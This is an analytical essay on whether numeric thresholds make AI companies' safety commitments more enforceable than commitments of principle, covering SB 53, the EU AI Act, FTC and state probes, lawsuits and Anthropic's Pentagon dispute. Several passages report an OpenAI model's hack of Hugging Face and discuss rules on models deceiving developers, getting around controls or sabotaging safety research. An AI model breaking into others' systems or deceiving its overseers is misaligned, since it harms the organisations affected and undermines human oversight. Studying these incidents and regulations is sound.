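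But legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it would not cover an outside tester. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a draft that required independent audits from 2030, but the final law left them out. The attorney general therefore depends heavily on what developers publish and what their employees report. Developers may redact trade secrets from their published documents but must keep the redacted information for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a case reaches court.

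### What companies remain free to rewrite

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own thresholds but lets them set those thresholds. They must review their frameworks once a year and can change them at any time. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish both documents on 31 March. The attorney general could sue if the justification was misleading, but the law sets no standard for the change itself.

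The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to avoid numbers. A developer that promises to stop a job within 35 seconds can be fined for taking 50, but one that promises to stop it "promptly" can argue that 50 seconds was prompt. The law could correct this by requiring each company to set its own figure for certain quantities, such as a maximum response time or a minimum number of test attempts.

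Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in documents separate from the ones they write to comply with the law. In a footnote to its RSP, Anthropic says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". California may therefore be unable to enforce a threshold that appears only in the RSP, although Anthropic could still break the law by making misleading statements about it.

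OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face exposed another gap. The incident did not trigger SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. A model could therefore break into several companies' systems without its developer having to report it.

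In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would replace a very high threshold of harm with a description of the dangerous act, and it would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. That concern is fair if the new duties would apply to small developers, but weaker if they would apply only above the $500 million revenue line. The changes Constantin describes would widen the law's coverage but still leave companies free to rewrite their thresholds.

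### Europe's power over the model

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more control over what a company does. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

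California's law holds a company to its own framework, while the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risk, whatever threshold they have chosen. Under a voluntary code of practice, companies can use a safety framework to help show that they comply with the Act. But a company that followed a weak framework could still break European law, and rewriting the framework would not change its legal duty.

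This makes the EU's duty harder to evade, but probably also makes a breach harder to prove. The compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP helps determine which models the duty covers, but there is no numeric threshold for how much risk reduction is enough. The Commission would have to show that a provider had done too little, using evidence about a particular model that the provider knows better than the Commission does.

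### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

SB 53's first public test concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with this rating, to prevent it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

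OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown that ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

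Even on OpenAI's interpretation, there was no agreed way to tell whether the condition applied. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already come top in public tests of autonomous work. If the framework had included a figure, such as a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, both sides could have compared it with the test results. They would still have disagreed about whether autonomy was a condition at all, because that depended on how they interpreted a sentence in the framework.

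The complaint also raises the question of whether OpenAI's explanation in the safety report clarified its framework or changed it. SB 53 required the company to publish a modified framework with a justification if the explanation materially changed it, but not if the explanation only stated what the framework had always meant. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

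In February, the California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating. Nolan reports that penalties could run into the millions, but at $1 million per violation, reaching that total would take more than one violation. The penalty would also come after the release, and SB 53 itself does not give the attorney general the power to take the model off the market. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

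### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can investigate a broken promise without a special AI law because it already has the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had not accused either company of breaking a particular threshold.

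A number could make deception easier to prove. The agency could check OpenAI's 20% compute pledge against the company's records, but it would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to take safety seriously. It would also have to show that the statement was likely to affect consumers' choices, and few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's research budget. A claim in advertising to schools about how often a model refuses dangerous requests would be a better target.

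The remedy could go beyond disclosure, since FTC cases often end in a settlement that requires a company to run a compliance programme with regular outside assessments for many years. Such an order could make a threshold binding even if the company later changed its website. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models. Curi also notes the company's complaint that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. An agency may choose its targets for political reasons. A clear number offers some protection, because a company that met it can prove that it did.

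State attorneys general have made more direct demands. On 3 August 2026, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records and protect staff who reported wrongdoing. They also told it to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it showed that it could do so "in a controlled and responsible way".

The attorneys general's letter concerned OpenAI's conduct as well as its disclosures. But it was a demand, not a court order, and they did not specify what evidence would be enough for testing to resume. They relied on consumer protection and privacy law and did not mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They did not need to show that OpenAI had broken its own rules, because they could point to an intrusion into another company's systems.

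### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and alleges that five practices are unlawful, including the pursuit of superintelligence and of self-improving AI (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

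The suit's main evidence is recent incidents and the executives' own warnings, and it does not depend on a broken threshold. But a company's thresholds could still become evidence in a case like this. Two days before the filing, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold meant to detect the onset of recursive self-improvement, one of the practices the plaintiffs want to stop. If courts treated such announcements as admissions, companies would have another reason to avoid making them.

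This remedy would cover more of the companies' conduct than any other in this section, but it would be hard to obtain. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A judge would also have to define a prohibited model precisely enough for the companies to know what they could build. A number would be most useful at that stage, because an order against training any model above a stated amount of compute would be easier to obey and enforce than an order against "advanced" AI, even though compute is an imperfect measure of danger.

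A smaller case shows that a plaintiff can use a company's number to support a demand without having a legal right to what they demand. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff from Hawaii asks for a pause on OpenAI's products in the state until the company takes several safety measures, including reinstating its commitment to spend "20 percent of resources" on alignment and safety research. Like the senators in 2024, the plaintiff asks for more than OpenAI originally pledged.

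A promise on a website is not normally a contract with the public, because readers give nothing in return. Courts sometimes enforce a promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. A researcher who gave up another job to join OpenAI's Superalignment team because of the pledge might have a better argument than a member of the public. But OpenAI's pledge was unclear, and the researcher would need a clear promise to rely on.

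Elon Musk's case against OpenAI rested mainly on the principle that the company had to remain true to the charitable purpose he had helped to fund. He had no agreement with OpenAI that capped profits, because OpenAI introduced its cap after he had left the board. Figures such as the combined profit targets of $275 billion served as evidence of what the charity had lost. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial, so investors had already exchanged their capped stakes by the time the terms of the caps came out in court. Restoring the cap at that point would have required a court to undo those exchanges, which is much harder than preventing them.

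### Misleading investors

Investors have stronger rights than the public when a company misleads them. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Companies normally have some statutory protection for forecasts, but not in an initial public offering. That exception matters for Anthropic because a forecast can be enough to meet its threshold for doubled progress.

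General warnings give a company some protection from shareholder lawsuits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After reading that, a shareholder could hardly claim to have thought the business was safe. But a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a filing that presented security risks as hypothetical after Google had discovered a serious flaw. That precedent may help explain why Anthropic revised its prospectus so quickly as its view of the threshold changed.

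Numbers make these cases easier to bring. Anthropic's August risk report described the acceleration of research as less than twofold, when the company's central estimate was just below 2. If a prospectus had said the same, the statement would have been literally true, but investors could argue that it left out facts they needed to understand it. The Supreme Court has held that even an honest opinion in a prospectus can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. If the company had promised only to watch for "significant" acceleration, investors would have had much less to compare with its internal estimates.

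Shareholders would still need to have lost money. News that a company's research has doubled in speed might raise its share price, leaving shareholders little to recover even if the company had hidden a serious danger. If the news lowered the price, damages could be large. In a $50 billion offering, a misstatement that accounted for a 2% fall below the offer price could cost the company $1 billion, or 1,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Shareholders would receive that money, and the company could keep using the model once it had corrected the prospectus.

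## Do numeric thresholds hold better than commitments of principle?

A number can make a broken promise easier to prove, but that doesn't mean companies are more likely to keep it. A fair comparison of numeric and verbal promises has to cover how easily outsiders can detect a breach, how easily the company can rewrite or game the promise, what consequences a breach has, and how well the promise fits cases nobody foresaw. The two forms also overlap, since a ban on weapons work contains no number but is much closer to a bright-line rule than a promise to build "socially beneficial" AI is.

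### Two bans on military work

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the four categories were weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google had just confirmed that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the U.S. military. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how the company would be accountable for following its principles.

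Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. In *Responsible AI*, Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The removal was easy to detect, and *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed it from screenshots of the old page. Two weeks later a group of senators wrote to Pichai, but they could not force Google to restore the list.

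A breach would have been harder to spot while the list was in force. Pichai had said Google would keep working with the military on noncombat uses such as search and rescue. Software that finds a stranded hiker in drone footage can also find an enemy soldier, so whether Google was helping to build a weapon could depend on how the customer used the product.

OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then deleted those words but kept a narrower ban on using its products to develop or use weapons. It said the old wording left it unclear whether some beneficial projects were allowed, such as cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency. That complaint is reasonable, since such a broad ban might also have ruled out software for a military hospital. But OpenAI could have made an exception for such projects and kept the rest of the ban.

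### A principle with a probability attached

OpenAI's 2018 charter combines a principle with numbers. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The charter does not specify who estimates that chance or who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, so the probability and time period do little to make the clause enforceable. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and the word "typical" lets OpenAI choose a different trigger. The test also seems to apply to one project at a time. If three careful rivals each had an independent 30% chance of success within two years, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would succeed, yet none would meet the condition. OpenAI has not announced that any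 rival has met it.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute over these limits. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

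On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage, or might use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

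Keeping the promise was expensive. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company feared that the full sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's annual value.

Anthropic kept its limits on military use in the same week that it dropped its commitment to pause. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removed the pause took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic had argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The same reasoning could have justified dropping the military limits, since a competitor was ready to supply the Pentagon. Both commitments were in words, so their form does not explain why Anthropic kept one and dropped the other. Anthropic may have kept the military limits because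 they concerned what it would itself take part in, while the pause was meant to influence how the whole industry developed.

Anthropic could not detect a breach of the limits it defended because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A numeric limit would have had the same problem and might have been easier to evade. If "mass" surveillance had meant searches covering more than 1,000 Americans, a hundred searches of 999 people each, with no overlap, would have covered 99,900 people without breaching the limit.

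The wording caused trouble too. The Pentagon and Anthropic reportedly disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer can plan around a number more easily than it can predict what a supplier's values will lead it to refuse next.

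### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the sanctions in two courts, under different supply chain laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked them temporarily in March. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that she struck them down on 27 August for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

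The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a second designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the dispute was about an essential contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so.

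The courts in both cases were deciding how severely a government may punish a company for keeping a promise, not whether Anthropic had to abandon its limits. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. A company could also be punished for keeping a numeric commitment if a powerful customer dislikes the number.

### Grading the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments that the White House began collecting in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 items and gave each company one point for every item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

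The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%). Companies did badly on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 23%, apparently because Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the tables.

None of the 30 items sets a quantity, so the study cannot compare numeric commitments with verbal ones. But it can help test whether companies kept specific promises more often than vague ones. Seven of the items, including "protect children" and "advance privacy", come from two very broad commitments to research social risks and to address society's greatest challenges. The scores, calculated from the paper's tables, are as follows.

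| Items | Number of items | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|
| The two broadest commitments | 7 | 46% |
| The other six commitments | 23 | 55% |
| The other six, without watermarking | 19 | 48% |

Specific items scored higher than vague ones mostly because of audio and image watermarking, where companies that made neither audio nor images got full marks. Without watermarking, the gap is only two percentage points. The researchers also scored vague items leniently. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Stricter scoring might have widened the gap.

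Scores varied widely between commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models, and all 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, which required only a single membership. Only two shared non-public information with the government in a way that met the researchers' standard. Programmes that reward people for finding flaws averaged only 34%, even though they are easy to publicise. Which company made a promise predicted the score much better than how the promise was worded. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%.

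These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The scores also depend on judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. Two people awarding points at random about half the time would agree on 50%, so the scorers achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, and recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

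### A deadline in Seoul

At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including thresholds for intolerable risk, by the next summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise by then. METR later counted 12 companies with published policies, when 20 had signed the commitments.

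The deadline let outsiders see immediately which companies were late, but companies faced no penalty for missing it. The content of the frameworks was a bigger problem. SaferAI graded 12 frameworks and gave them all low marks for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Companies were more willing to publish a framework by a certain date than to commit to a measurable limit in it.

### Rules and principles in accounting

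Accounting researchers have tested numeric thresholds against principles directly, often using leases. A company that leases a machine for most of its useful life has in effect borrowed money to buy it, but may prefer to keep that debt off its balance sheet. One test under the old American rules counted a lease as debt if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's life. A lease on a machine that lasts ten years therefore fell outside that test if it ran for slightly less than seven and a half years. The international standard instead asked whether the lease transferred "substantially all" the risks and rewards of ownership.

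Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers. They varied the precision of the accounting standard and the strength of the company's audit committee (the directors who oversee its accounts). The executives were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard. They also agreed with one another more, although precise rules are supposed to produce consistency. A strong audit committee reduced aggressive reporting under the precise standard.

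Brattle's *How principles based accounting standards impact litigation* (2017) puts the number of participants at nearly 100 and suggests that fear of litigation may explain findings like these. An executive who stays just inside a precise rule can cite it in court, while one who relies on a vague standard has to defend the decision itself.

Other studies found similar results. *Effects of the type of accounting standards and motivation* reports an experiment with 96 accounting students, in which participants with a motive to report aggressively did so more often under rules than under principles. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins, 2012) examined how large companies classified actual leases between 2007 and 2009 and found a pattern consistent with the experiments. It compared companies using American and international standards,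 so differences between countries' legal systems could explain some of the result.

The experiments are the best evidence that numeric thresholds encourage gaming, but their results can't be applied directly to AI companies. The executives judged hypothetical leases under standards someone else had written. In real life they would also have faced auditors, regulators and shareholders who could sue. An AI company that writes its own principle and judges its own compliance has much less to fear from interpreting that principle in its own favor. If fear of being second-guessed explains the results, replacing a number with a principle could make an unsupervised company behave worse.

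### The cases side by side

| Commitment | Form | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute for safety | Number | Not without internal records | Staff reported getting far less, and OpenAI reworded the pledge |
| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns | Number, in contracts | Investors could | Removed before profits reached it |
| Anthropic's three-month testing interval | Number | Only if Anthropic disclosed it | Missed by three days, then doubled |
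| Tallinn's minimum for grants | Number | Yes, from published figures | Exceeded in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024 |
| Google's ban on AI for weapons | Words | Sometimes | Removed |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Words | Sometimes | Narrowed |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Words | Partly | Removed |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Words | No | Kept, despite sanctions |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | Words, with a probability and a period | No | Not yet applied |

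One of the four numeric commitments held, and so did one of the four stated only in words. One different outcome would change either rate by 25 percentage points, so the equal rates are very weak evidence that the two forms are equally reliable. Most of these cases are also well known because something went wrong or became controversial, so a company that quietly met a numeric target for years would probably not appear in the table.

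The stakes also differed, since Tallinn had chosen a minimum he could always afford, while Anthropic risked billions of dollars. A better test would compare promises by the same company, at similar cost, that differ only in wording, but no company has provided one.

The table suggests that the number of people who have to agree to a change matters more than the form of the promise. OpenAI's profit cap lasted six years and seven months, one month less than Google's weapons ban. Google could end its ban by editing a web page, and the public received nothing in return when it did. OpenAI had to win over investors, its nonprofit's board and two attorneys general to remove the cap, and it gave the nonprofit shares in exchange.

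### Combining a number, a purpose and an outside judge

A company could combine the two forms by publishing a number and the purpose behind it, and letting an outside judge apply both. The number would make some breaches obvious, and the judge could use the purpose to handle gaming and unforeseen cases.

Suppose a numeric test misses 20% of dangerous models and the judge misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent and either can block a release, only 6% of dangerous models will get past both. But if each wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, together they will block 19%. The benefit depends on the judge having separate evidence, because a judge who sees only the company's own test results will tend to make the same mistakes as the test.

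Accounting research supports giving an important role to whoever judges compliance. In Agoglia and colleagues' experiments, strong audit committees reduced the harm done by a precise rule. *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type* (Jamal and Tan, 2010) tested experienced financial managers who had an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet. A principles-based standard reduced aggressive reporting only when the auditor also cared about the principle behind it.

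The 3% rule that applied to Enron had a number, a purpose and an auditor to check both, but these were not enough because the auditor was not independent.

A stated purpose can weaken a numeric threshold as well as strengthen it. In July 2026, Anthropic cited the purpose of its threshold for doubled progress when it adopted an interpretation that made the threshold harder to reach. To keep a company from using the purpose as an excuse, the judge could be allowed to demand more caution than the number requires, but never less.

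OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California has part of this design, because the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can be stricter than the company's risk thresholds. But the foundation's and company's boards overlap so much that the committee is not very independent. A court would be more independent if California brought a dispute, but it would have to apply a safety principle without a numeric threshold.
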